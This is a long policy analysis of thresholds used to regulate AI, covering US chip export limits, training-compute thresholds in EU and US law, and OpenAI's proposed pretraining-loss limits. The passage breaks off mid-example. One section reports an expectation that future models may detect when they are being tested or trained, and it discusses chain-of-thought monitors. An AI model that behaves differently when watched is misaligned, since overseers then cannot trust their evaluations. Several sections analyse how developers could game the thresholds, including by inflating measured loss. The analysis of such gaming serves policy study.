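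Some critics object to the controls however the bureau measures a chip. Companies that commented on the 2022 rule warned that foreign manufacturers would redesign their products to avoid American parts, and a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that Chinese products would fill the gap. By late 2025 US officials seem to have accepted part of this view. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that Chinese firms had intensified work on their own chips since the first bans, and that Huawei's Ascend 910C had made significant progress in training and running models. A better proxy would not have answered this objection and might have made the problem worse, since a limit that no useful chip could stay below would have given Chinese buyers a stronger reason to turn to Huawei.

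### What a vaguer standard costs

The bureau could have banned any chip that would substantially help China build advanced AI, and left the details to officials. Companies then couldn't have designed products to fall just below the limit, because they wouldn't have known what it was. But they also couldn't have known whether a product that takes years to develop would be legal when it was ready.

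Part of the 2022 rule covered items elsewhere on the control list that met or exceeded the limits, without naming them. Exporters complained that this catch-all was burdensome and perhaps impossible to follow, and one commenter warned that small firms would "over-comply" by giving up legitimate sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security rejected the claim that only a few experts could understand its rules, but in 2023 it simplified them by replacing the catch-all with nine named categories.

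In April 2025 the government told Nvidia directly that the H20 now needed a licence. Nvidia disclosed that the requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link bandwidth or a combination of the two. TPP measures neither, so officials had identified the right problem. But Nvidia had designed the H20 to meet the published limits, and it expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use. In July it announced that the government had assured it that licences would be granted. After an experience like this, a firm may trust the next published limit less and have less reason to invest in complying with it.

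A limit with wider reach can fail for political reasons. In January 2025 the Commerce Department announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended chip controls to much of the world and exempted certain allies. *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (Semafor, 2025) quotes Nvidia's objection that the rules "would do nothing to enhance US security". In May 2025 the next administration said it would not enforce the rule.

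### The 2026 rules

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, in return for a 25% payment to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. Exporters still need a licence, but the bureau now considers applications case by case, with no presumption of refusal, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. A chip must meet both conditions, so a company can no longer qualify by cutting only whichever feature is cheaper to reduce. The bureau's earlier thresholds did not count memory.

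AMD's MI325X is another chip just below the limit. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a post on a vendor's blog, gives it a TPP of 20,800, within 1% of the limit. This time, however, AMD was already selling the chip when the limit was set, and the bureau named it as an example of what the new policy should cover. A product's closeness to a threshold is therefore weak evidence of gaming unless one also knows which came first.

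The bureau attached several conditions that make another H20 unlikely:

- The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the bureau published the rule.
- The exporter must explain any change to the chip's specifications since its launch.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment, where the 2022 rule had relied on the brochure.
- The combined TPP of the chips sent to China may not exceed half of the combined TPP that US customers have received of the same product.

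The last condition, which caps a chip's sales to China at half its American sales, would probably be enough on its own. A chip designed only for China has no American sales, so its cap would be zero. The cap also works without a sharp threshold for the individual chip, since a company gains very little by making each chip slightly weaker.

These are the best defences against gaming in the sequence, but they come with by far the most generous limit. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, nearly seven times that of the H20, and Tom's Hardware describes it as fully capable of training modern models. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, argued that sales under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Whether or not he is right, his argument is about where the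 threshold should be, and careful measurement can't make up for a threshold in the wrong place.

Case-by-case review brings back some of the unpredictability of a vaguer standard, because a chip below both limits may still not get a licence. The bureau expects the change to add about 100 applications a year.

Throughout this period Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries. A commenter pointed this out after the 2022 rule, and the bureau replied in 2023 that it was concerned too. That year it restricted exports to foreign data centres owned by Chinese companies, but Chinese customers could still rent from other owners. The bureau released a broader rule on 16 November 2026, due to take effect three days later. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a licence under this rule to send covered chips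 to any data centre that they know will give companies based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million TPP in total. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), the bureau presumes that the supplier knows this if the data centre will not or cannot identify its customers well enough, and it has not settled which factors it will weigh when it reviews applications.

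Twelve million TPP is the combined score of about 758 H200s. Because the limit applies to the total, making each chip weaker no longer helps. But an operator offering access to 750 H200s still falls below the threshold, while one offering 760 does not, so some operators will presumably settle at 750. To stop operators from splitting chips between sites, the bureau adds together data centres that share computing resources or workloads. A customer could perhaps still rent 750 chips at each of several data centres that share nothing. This would work well for running many copies of a finished model, though poorly for training one large model.

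## Training compute as a legal threshold in Europe and the United States

Legislators in Europe and the United States use training compute, the total arithmetic done to train a model, to decide which AI models need extra scrutiny. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. Unlike the chip limits, which are set in operations per second, these legal thresholds are based on all the operations used in training.

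A compute threshold is meant to track how capable or dangerous a model is. Nobody can test that before the model exists, but developers know roughly how much compute they will use because they have to reserve chips in advance. Auditors can also check the figure afterwards and compare it between companies, according to an essay by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, and members of Google DeepMind's policy newsletter.

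Compute also costs money, which keeps small developers from crossing a threshold by accident. An H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. At that rate, 10²⁵ FLOP takes 7 million chip-hours, or about $14 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and 10²⁶ FLOP costs ten times as much. Outsiders can partly check a developer's claims, because tens of thousands of chips and the electricity they use are hard to hide.

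### The thresholds and their legal status

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose a "systemic risk". *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, an article in a German trade magazine, lists the developer's extra duties: assessing risks, testing the model for dangerous abilities, securing it against theft and reporting serious incidents. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the threshold. It may then argue that the model is an exception and poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute, based on factors such as its abilities or number of users, and it can change the 10²⁵ figure without a full revision of the Act.

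The threshold used in the United States is ten times as high as the European Union's. It first appeared in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, and California and New York later put it into law.

| Rule | Compute test | Other test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | more than 10²⁵ FLOP | the Commission may designate models below the line | duties since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
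| Biden's executive order | more than 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | none | revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | more than 10²⁶ | heavier duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | in force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | more than 10²⁶ | annual revenue above $500 million for large developers | takes effect in January 2027 |

The EU amended its AI Act in July 2026 and postponed many of the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. The duties for the largest general-purpose models stayed on schedule, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act takes full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

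In California, any developer that trains a model above the compute threshold must publish a report when it releases that model, and must tell the state about serious safety incidents. Only developers whose revenue also exceeds a set amount must publish a full safety framework and follow it. This exempts small firms from the framework requirement, along with any laboratory that has billions in funding but no product to sell yet.

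### How to estimate a training run

In a dense model, every parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that make up the model) takes part in processing every token. The usual estimate for such a model is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes 2, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, or another 4.

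Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²), or 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is nearly four times the EU threshold and matches the figure that *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* credits to the Austrian regulator RTR. Meta also trained a version with 70 billion parameters on about 15 trillion tokens. Its estimated compute is 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold. It would have needed about 24 trillion tokens to cross it.

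The other method multiplies the chip-hours used by the chip's top speed and by the share of that speed the developer achieved. Meta reported 30.84 million H100 hours for the 405B model. At 40% of top speed, this gives 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 16% more than the first method. In a report for the European Commission, *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) discuss comparing the two methods to verify what a developer declares. They also discuss protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters, which would help detect training runs that a developer doesn't declare.

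An error of 16% doesn't matter for a model at four times the threshold, but it could put a model at 95% of the threshold on the wrong side. The harder problem is that most leading developers, unlike Meta, don't publish their numbers, so outsiders have to guess the size of the model, the amount of training text and the number of chips.

### Better algorithms

The most straightforward way for compute to become outdated as a proxy for ability is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, through better training data, model designs and training methods. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, after three years a model just below an unchanged threshold will be as capable as one that originally needed eight times as much compute.

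Vladimir Nesov, a commenter who estimates the size of AI models from public information, gives a rough example in a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). He supposes that Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that methods from later that year made training about three times as efficient. A developer could then train an equally capable model with 10²⁶ FLOP and have no obligations for it under California's law, which covers only models above that figure. Both of his numbers are guesses, but a threefold gain is plausible.

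A regulator could respond by lowering the threshold on a schedule, and Epoch AI accepts that periodic updates could deal with more efficient pretraining if nothing else changed. However, the right schedule would be hard to find. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, a method makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. An efficiency gain that a leading company measures on its largest runs may therefore overstate how much a small developer gains. This is mildly good news for compute thresholds because it slows the arrival of very capable models made by small developers, though it does nothing about large developers.

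### Reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and tools

Epoch AI estimates that pretraining accounted for 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers have since learned to make models much more capable after pretraining, by using reinforcement learning to teach them to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions, while its reasoning model o1 scored 77%. On the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark, GPT-4o scored 50% and o1 scored 95%. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI probably built o1 on GPT-4o and that the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, but OpenAI has confirmed neither.

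A legal threshold on training compute counts every operation equally, so a small amount of extra training barely moves a model toward the threshold, even when it greatly improves the model. A model pretrained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would reach only 9.9 × 10²⁴ after another 10%, still below the EU threshold of 10²⁵, even if its scores had nearly doubled.

The evidence is better for DeepSeek. Its V3 model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on any one token, and the formula counts only those. V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning to make a reasoning model, R1-Zero, whose score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during that training. Epoch AI estimates that the reinforcement learning took a fifth as much compute as pretraining. The total is about 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well under half the EU threshold.

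This blind spot may shrink somewhat. According to Epoch AI, the compute used for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining, and could soon make up most of the total. Reinforcement learning on that scale would at least show up in the count, but a regulator still could not tell from the combined total how much ability each kind of training had produced.

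A count of training compute leaves out any capability a model gains after training. The same model becomes more capable when it can reason for longer on a hard question, search the web, or work inside software such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which gives it tools for programming. A regulator concerned about what people can do with a model would need to test it with its tools, and test it again as the tools improve.

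### Distillation and modified models

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". An early example was DistilBERT, which Epoch AI describes as keeping 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the compute. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, never releases it, and uses 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a student. The student is below every threshold in the table if the law counts only its own training. Counting the teacher's training as well would put the student above all of them, along with every small model that the company distils from that teacher to run on a phone.

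Epoch AI reports that current policies typically count only the student's training compute. An earlier version of New York's law, which the legislature passed in June 2025, covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute. At the prices assumed above, that would buy about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Developers also train models on synthetic data, which is text generated by other models. For Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, generating this text took about a quarter of the pretraining budget. The EU counts the compute for synthetic data, while Biden's executive order did not, so the same model could have had two different official totals. Both approaches leave gaps because developers now also use models to grade answers, filter training text and build practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and it is hard to say how much of that work should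 count toward any one model's total.

When a company fine-tunes another developer's model by training it further, regulators have to decide who is responsible for the result. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission proposed that the company should take on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This rule exempts thousands of firms that make small adjustments, which seems sensible. But the reinforcement learning that turned DeepSeek's V3 into R1-Zero used only a fifth of V3's training compute, so an outside company that transformed another developer's model as thoroughly would stay below the threshold.

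### Anthropic's disclosure

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. "In many cases they used considerably less," he added (quoted by backslashN). He was replying to an OpenAI proposal to limit models by their pretraining loss. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, made the same claim on X that day, adding that it included models that had pushed the frontier of capabilities and that the totals covered reinforcement learning and the rest of post-training.

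The disclosure surprised people who follow the subject closely. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, had quoted an outside guess of about 10²⁷ FLOP for that model and found it roughly in line with the long-run trend. Nesov had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ for the Opus 4 models and now thinks he was probably several times too high. The guess about Mythos could still be right, because "most" leaves room for a few larger models, and Nesov expects the Mythos and Fable models did use more than 10²⁶. But the disclosure shows how little outsiders can verify when a developer publishes neither the size of its models nor its training data.

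Under California's law, Anthropic counts as a frontier developer if it has trained even one model above 10²⁶ FLOP, and its revenue brings the heavier duties as well. It then has to publish a safety framework, but the law requires a separate report only for each model above the threshold, so some of the models that advanced the frontier in 2026 would have needed no report. If Anthropic had trained no model above 10²⁶ FLOP, the law's frontier duties would not apply to it, although it is one of the world's leading developers. The public has lost little so far because Anthropic publishes long system cards for its models anyway, but a less forthcoming company with equally efficient methods could publish nothing.

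The EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP can cover models that fall below 10²⁶. In March 2025 Anthropic corrected the writer Ethan Mollick, telling him that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (quoted in Willison, 2025). At the prices assumed above, $30 million buys about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the EU threshold. The 2026 models that used "considerably less" than 10²⁶ FLOP may still be above 10²⁵, but Anthropic has not said how much less they used. The EU also counts compute used to generate synthetic data, so a model's official total could exceed the compute used in its own training run.

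Kaplan expects the problem to get worse. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports his view that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the recent gains in ability. He thinks that as AI makes research more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in any one training run, even with no limit on the pace of its internal research. Compute would still matter a great deal, but much of it would go into experiments and synthetic data and would not count toward the total for a single run.

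All of this comes from Anthropic's own account, which no outsider has audited. However, the company seems to be arguing against its narrow interest. It supported California's law with the 10²⁶ threshold, and since June 2026 it has called for 10²⁵. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* reports that McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so the lower threshold might cover more of its models than of theirs. He also acknowledged that publishing the information puts Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage.

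The disclosure may matter even more for proposed international agreements than for these laws, because several of the proposals depend on monitoring large computing clusters. backslashN points to one, called Plan A, which would let developers share new algorithms openly on the assumption that inspectors are watching every cluster large enough to make use of them. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 32,000 H100s for three months, and inspectors could probably find a cluster of that size. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 3,200 H100s for the same period, and there are many more clusters of that size. The smaller run could also be done in 13 months on 750 H200s, just below the American limit on remote access to chips.

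### Drift or avoidance

Drift is honest when a developer adopts a method because it saves money or improves the model, and the compute total falls as a side effect. Avoidance means arranging the training to bring the total below a legal threshold. For example, a developer could stop a run early, have another company generate its synthetic data, or describe one long run as the training of two separate models.

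There seems to be no documented case of a developer keeping a model's training compute just under 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP to avoid regulation, but this offers limited reassurance. Nvidia published its chips' specifications, whereas most developers keep their training compute secret, so outsiders couldn't see if several models were clustered at 97% of a threshold.

Anthropic's disclosures suggest that it did not keep training compute below the legal threshold to avoid regulation. A company avoiding a limit would probably stop just short of it, as Nvidia did, but many Claude models were apparently far below 10²⁶. Sonnet 3.7 was already below it before California passed its law. Anthropic also had good commercial reasons to use less compute, since its chips are expensive and smaller models cost less to run.

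The incentive to avoid the American thresholds has also been weak. Nvidia stood to lose the Chinese market, whereas a developer above 10²⁶ FLOP in California mainly has to publish documents, many of which the leading companies were already publishing. Developers would have more reason to stay below the threshold if crossing it brought a heavier burden, such as a delay before release. Avoidance has also become easier, because a developer with efficient methods gives up less by staying below. Distillation and synthetic data have ordinary commercial uses, so a regulator would find it hard to prove that a company had chosen them to evade the law.

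### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of these thresholds usually argue that compute doesn't have to measure danger precisely. Epoch AI suggests that it could be used to pick out models that deserve scrutiny, which would then be tested directly. Such a filter can flag many harmless models and still be useful, as long as it rarely misses a dangerous one.

This is a good defence of the EU's design but a weaker one of California's. In the EU, a developer can contest a false alarm, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model that the filter missed. In California, a model that uses 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP is outside the definition, whatever tests might reveal about it. Starting in January 2027, a state department must recommend updates to California's definitions every year, but the legislature would have to act on them. The disclosure about Claude matters mainly because it shows that a filter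 at 10²⁶ FLOP has missed models at the frontier, and a first filter should above all avoid such misses.

Lowering the threshold could also bring smaller companies under the law. In October 2026 the technology investor David Sacks attacked a draft federal bill with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which he attributed to Anthropic. He warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A training run of that size costs roughly $14 million today, which most start-ups would not spend on one model, but chips get cheaper every year. A revenue test like California's would meet much of his objection, but it would exempt rich laboratories that have no sales.

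In Europe the 10²⁵ threshold is already in force, but critics say it is out of date. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, but it had not committed to doing so.

So Anthropic wants the United States to lower its threshold to the level that critics in Europe consider outdated. The two sides may be trying to measure different things. A threshold meant to catch models that can do a fixed amount of harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, should fall as algorithms improve, because the same ability needs less compute each year. If the aim is to catch only the few most advanced models, the threshold should rise as developers use more compute. The EU's definition mostly fits the second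 aim, since it refers to abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That favours raising the threshold, but Kaplan's disclosure makes this riskier than it looked in April. At 10²⁶ FLOP, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would probably not have been presumed to pose systemic risk, and the Commission would have had to designate the dangerous ones individually.

Erben and colleagues propose reviewing the threshold at regular intervals, with advice from expert groups. This would let the Commission correct for drift, and a fixed timetable would make it harder to change the threshold in response to one company's new model. But developers plan large training runs many months ahead and need to know which rules will apply when a run finishes. Erben and colleagues also propose that developers notify regulators when they commit resources to pretraining, before the run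 starts. The threshold in force on that date could then apply to the run.

California may soon count compute differently. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* describes recommendations from Governor Gavin Newsom's administration that include a cap on the computing power a company may use for AI research done by AI systems. The cap would cover experiments, which the total for a single training run leaves out. Regulators would also have to look inside a company and decide which of its computing counts as research. The recommendations go to a legislature that returns on 7 December 2026, and none of them is law yet.

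## OpenAI's proposal for limits based on pretraining loss

A limit on pretraining loss would avoid one of the main problems with a compute threshold. A more efficient training method can bring a model below a compute threshold without changing its loss, which measures how well it predicts text. In an OpenAI essay published on 22 November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies use loss, along with other measurements, to set common limits on development. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, took up the idea in a second essay on 30 November. Neither essay named a first limit, a date or a means of enforcement.

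### What loss and perplexity measure

At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To measure a base model, which has been through pretraining only, testers run it over text it has not seen and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average penalty over all N tokens:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

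Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the correct first token, p₂ is the probability it gave to the correct second token, and so on. If the model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the penalties are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, and the loss is 1.03. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

Perplexity expresses the same result differently:

perplexity = e^loss

A loss of 1.03 gives a perplexity of 2.8, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. People often use "perplexity" for both numbers. OpenAI's published figures are log-perplexities, another name for losses.

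The conversion depends on the base of the logarithm. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) defines perplexity with base e, as above, while Lambert's study notes, *Perplexity of a probability distribution*, use base 2. The table below assumes that OpenAI used base e, the usual choice in machine learning. With base 2, a log-perplexity of 0.99 would mean a perplexity of 1.99 instead of 2.69.

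| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4, productive step-by-step reasoning |
| about 0.76 | 2.14 | a model that began solving open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | further "transformative capabilities", not yet known |

The drop from 2.69 to 2.14 between the first ChatGPT and a model that does original mathematics understates the improvement on tokens that are hard to predict. OpenAI measures loss on its own code, and much of any code is easy to predict, such as a closing bracket or the second half of a variable's name. Suppose that every model predicts four in five tokens perfectly. The remaining fifth then accounts for all the loss, so the average loss on those hard tokens is 4.95 when the overall loss is 0.99 and 3.80 when it is 0.76. The typical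 probability that the model gives to a hard token therefore triples, from 0.7% to 2.2%.

### Why loss might track new abilities

Pachocki divides AI development into two parts. A company first pretrains a model on a very large amount of data, which he thinks gives the model its intelligence and abilities that are hard to predict. The company then uses prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to draw out what is already latent in the model. If he is right, new kinds of ability come mostly from better pretraining, and loss measures how far pretraining has progressed.

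He supports this with the history of OpenAI's models. GPT-2 was arguably the first that could consistently write coherent paragraphs, and GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. GPT-4 could reason usefully by writing out intermediate steps, which led OpenAI to develop reasoning models. Once the loss fell below 0.8, models became much better at cybersecurity and mathematics. Tests that were hard for GPT-3 were mostly too easy by the time of GPT-4, so the benchmarks changed completely over this period, but OpenAI's researchers tracked perplexity throughout.

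The mathematics results seem to have impressed Pachocki most. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year. When it upgraded to the model at 0.76, answers to long-standing questions began to appear one after another in a single Slack thread. He thinks the same could happen in pretraining research, perhaps as soon as 2027, because researchers there have often missed simple ideas for years. Better models would then find ways to lower the loss further, producing still better models. Pachocki also expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring, but probably not fast enough to keep up.

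The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the figures but notes that they changed little for years. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had about the same loss, despite being released almost three years apart. He infers that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. He accepts Pachocki's account of the mathematics results without accepting that the lower loss caused them because, he points out, everything about these models tends to improve at once.

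Pachocki also matched abilities to loss values after OpenAI had seen both. He stresses that nobody could have predicted where each ability would appear, so nobody could have set a limit of 0.80 in 2023 to catch dangerous hacking skills. His forecast for the window from 0.68 to 0.70 is a better test because he published it in advance. But "transformative capabilities" could describe almost anything impressive, so the forecast would be hard to prove wrong.

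Pachocki doesn't know what the next abilities will be, and he admits that OpenAI may not be testing for them. This is probably the best argument for his measure, because testers can only look for dangerous abilities somebody has thought of, whereas a limit on loss could stop development before an unexpected one appears. But the limit would have to be somewhat arbitrary, because nobody knows which abilities it is meant to prevent.

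### The common limits and the follow-up essay

Pachocki expects that models in the 0.68 to 0.70 window will be harder to audit with current methods and better at detecting when someone is testing or training them. He wants developers to agree, before anyone uses such models, on how to evaluate them and how to look for flaws in the written argument that they are safe. He also proposes common limits. Developers would promise to stay short of each one until they had passed a specific milestone in understanding what AI systems do and keeping watch over them. His only example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

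In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman propose that limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people should evolve as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman call perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and want companies to use it alongside other evaluations. They say the test for going beyond the first threshold should focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

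The comparison with IQ is a little misleading. An IQ score ranks a person among other people, while perplexity measures how well a model predicts a particular text. Neither essay shows how a person would score on perplexity, so a value of 0.70 can't by itself express a limit relative to people. Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot, in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

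Most of those details are still missing. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set no first limit or date. The second essay did not set them either, and according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, it also did not say who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rule. The plan relies on agreement between companies and gives governments no specific role. Kaplan, who replied for Anthropic on 4 December, understood it as something each laboratory could adopt on its own.

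OpenAI has a reasonable excuse for leaving the value open, because it wants other companies to help choose it. Its leaders also describe a real coordination problem. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security, which they say put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and it did not know whether its rivals were following comparable standards. But each company knows the pretraining loss of its own unreleased models, so in negotiations over a first limit, it can argue for a value that its next model will not reach but a rival's might.

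The proposal has some support at METR. Ajeya Cotra, who works there, called perplexity a natural metric to track and to use for limits in many possible schemes for pacing AI development. A colleague who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, was not sure it was exactly the right metric but thought it much better than compute, because efficiency gains account for a large part of the acceleration in AI research. The point about efficiency fits Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

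### The same model with a different tokenizer

The loss is an average per token, so it depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Tokenizers differ between companies. One might treat "unbelievable" as a single token, while another might split it into three. Longer tokens mean fewer predictions, but each prediction is harder.

Suppose two models read the same 1,000 bytes of text (an English letter usually takes one byte):

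| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the text | 250 | 200 |
| Loss per token | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Total loss | 200 | 200 |
| Bits per byte | 0.289 | 0.289 |

Both models gave the whole text the same probability, so they predicted it equally well. Yet an agreement that forbids any model with a loss below 0.85 would stop only Model A. Its developer could avoid the limit by retraining the model with longer tokens, without making it any less capable. This would be an easy way to optimise for the metric, and the developer could defend it as an ordinary engineering choice.

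The repair is to divide by something that the tokenizer cannot change. Every developer's copy of the text contains 1,000 bytes, so testers can add up the loss over the whole text and divide by the number of bytes. Dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, also converts the result from natural logarithms into bits:

bits per byte = (loss per token × number of tokens) ÷ (0.693 × number of bytes)

For both models this gives 200 ÷ 693, or 0.289 bits per byte, so any limit in that unit stops both or neither. A program that used either model's predictions could in principle store the 1,000 bytes in about 289 bits, or 36 bytes, which is why Pachocki calls a pretrained model a compressor.

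### Microsoft's figure

One other company, Microsoft, has published a comparable number. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, reported that its MAI-2 Base model had a log-perplexity of 0.819, about the same as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In a statement that thezvi quotes, Suleyman said that Microsoft used OpenAI's test set with permission and that its model has the same tokenizer as OpenAI's models, so both companies had divided the same text into the same tokens.

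Without the shared tokenizer, the loss would have been hard to interpret. If Microsoft's tokenizer had produced 10% fewer tokens, an equally good model would have had a loss per token of 0.819 ÷ 0.9, or 0.91, and would have looked no better than GPT-4. Suleyman expects companies will need to report bits per byte because their tokenizers differ. He also thinks they will need other test sets, since Microsoft's access to OpenAI's is a special case.

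### What a limit would have to fix

Bits per byte solves only the tokenizer problem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI uses a fixed snapshot of company code that it keeps out of training. Pachocki chose to publish these figures because OpenAI relies on them most, but he concedes that they are a poor measure of the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what those models were trained on. A future model with little code in its training data could also score poorly on this test even if it had learned a great deal of biology. A common limit would probably require tests on several kinds of text and a rule for combining the results.

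A developer near the limit also has a reason to make its model look worse than it is. On an ordinary benchmark, test questions that leak into the training data make a model look better than it is. A leak would lower the loss too, but this would hurt the developer by making the model appear closer to the forbidden range. To raise its loss, a developer that knew the test was mostly code could leave some code out of pretraining and teach it later, in post-training, which the measure does not cover. So the rule-maker has to keep the test text out of training data, and should also keep developers from knowing too much about it.

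OpenAI's private code is fairly well protected from leaks, but because it is private, outsiders can't check the published values, as Diario TI reports. Public text would let outsiders check the values, but it could end up in training data. An independent body could hold a secret collection of text and run each company's base model on it inside the company's own secure systems. It would need access to the base model, which companies rarely let outsiders use, and a way to confirm that it had the right one. The body could also write or collect new text every year and run older models on it, so that the series stayed comparable even if an old text leaked.

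The rule would have to specify how much earlier text a model may see before each prediction. A model can predict the next line of a program more easily from all the code before it than from only the last few lines. The rule would also have to define when pretraining ends. Pachocki acknowledges that progress in algorithms can blur the boundary between stages of training. This gives a developer some freedom to call the last part of pretraining something else and report the loss from just before it.

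Once everyone has agreed on all this, measuring loss takes less judgement than testing for dangerous abilities. Testers calculate probabilities and don't have to rework prompts or give the model tools to bring out its best performance. Two teams that use the same model, text and settings should get nearly the same answer. Testers can also measure loss during training, so a company could stop a run before it crossed the limit.

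### The weaknesses Pachocki concedes

Pachocki lists four weaknesses. Besides the difficulty of comparing laboratories, he notes that perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* shows that lower perplexity does not even guarantee more correct predictions, because a model pays heavily for being confidently wrong. In an invented case, two models each choose between two possible answers:

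- The first is right 90% of the time and always gives its preferred answer a probability of 90%. Its loss is 0.33.
- The second is right 92% of the time but always gives its preferred answer 99.9%. Its loss is 0.55.

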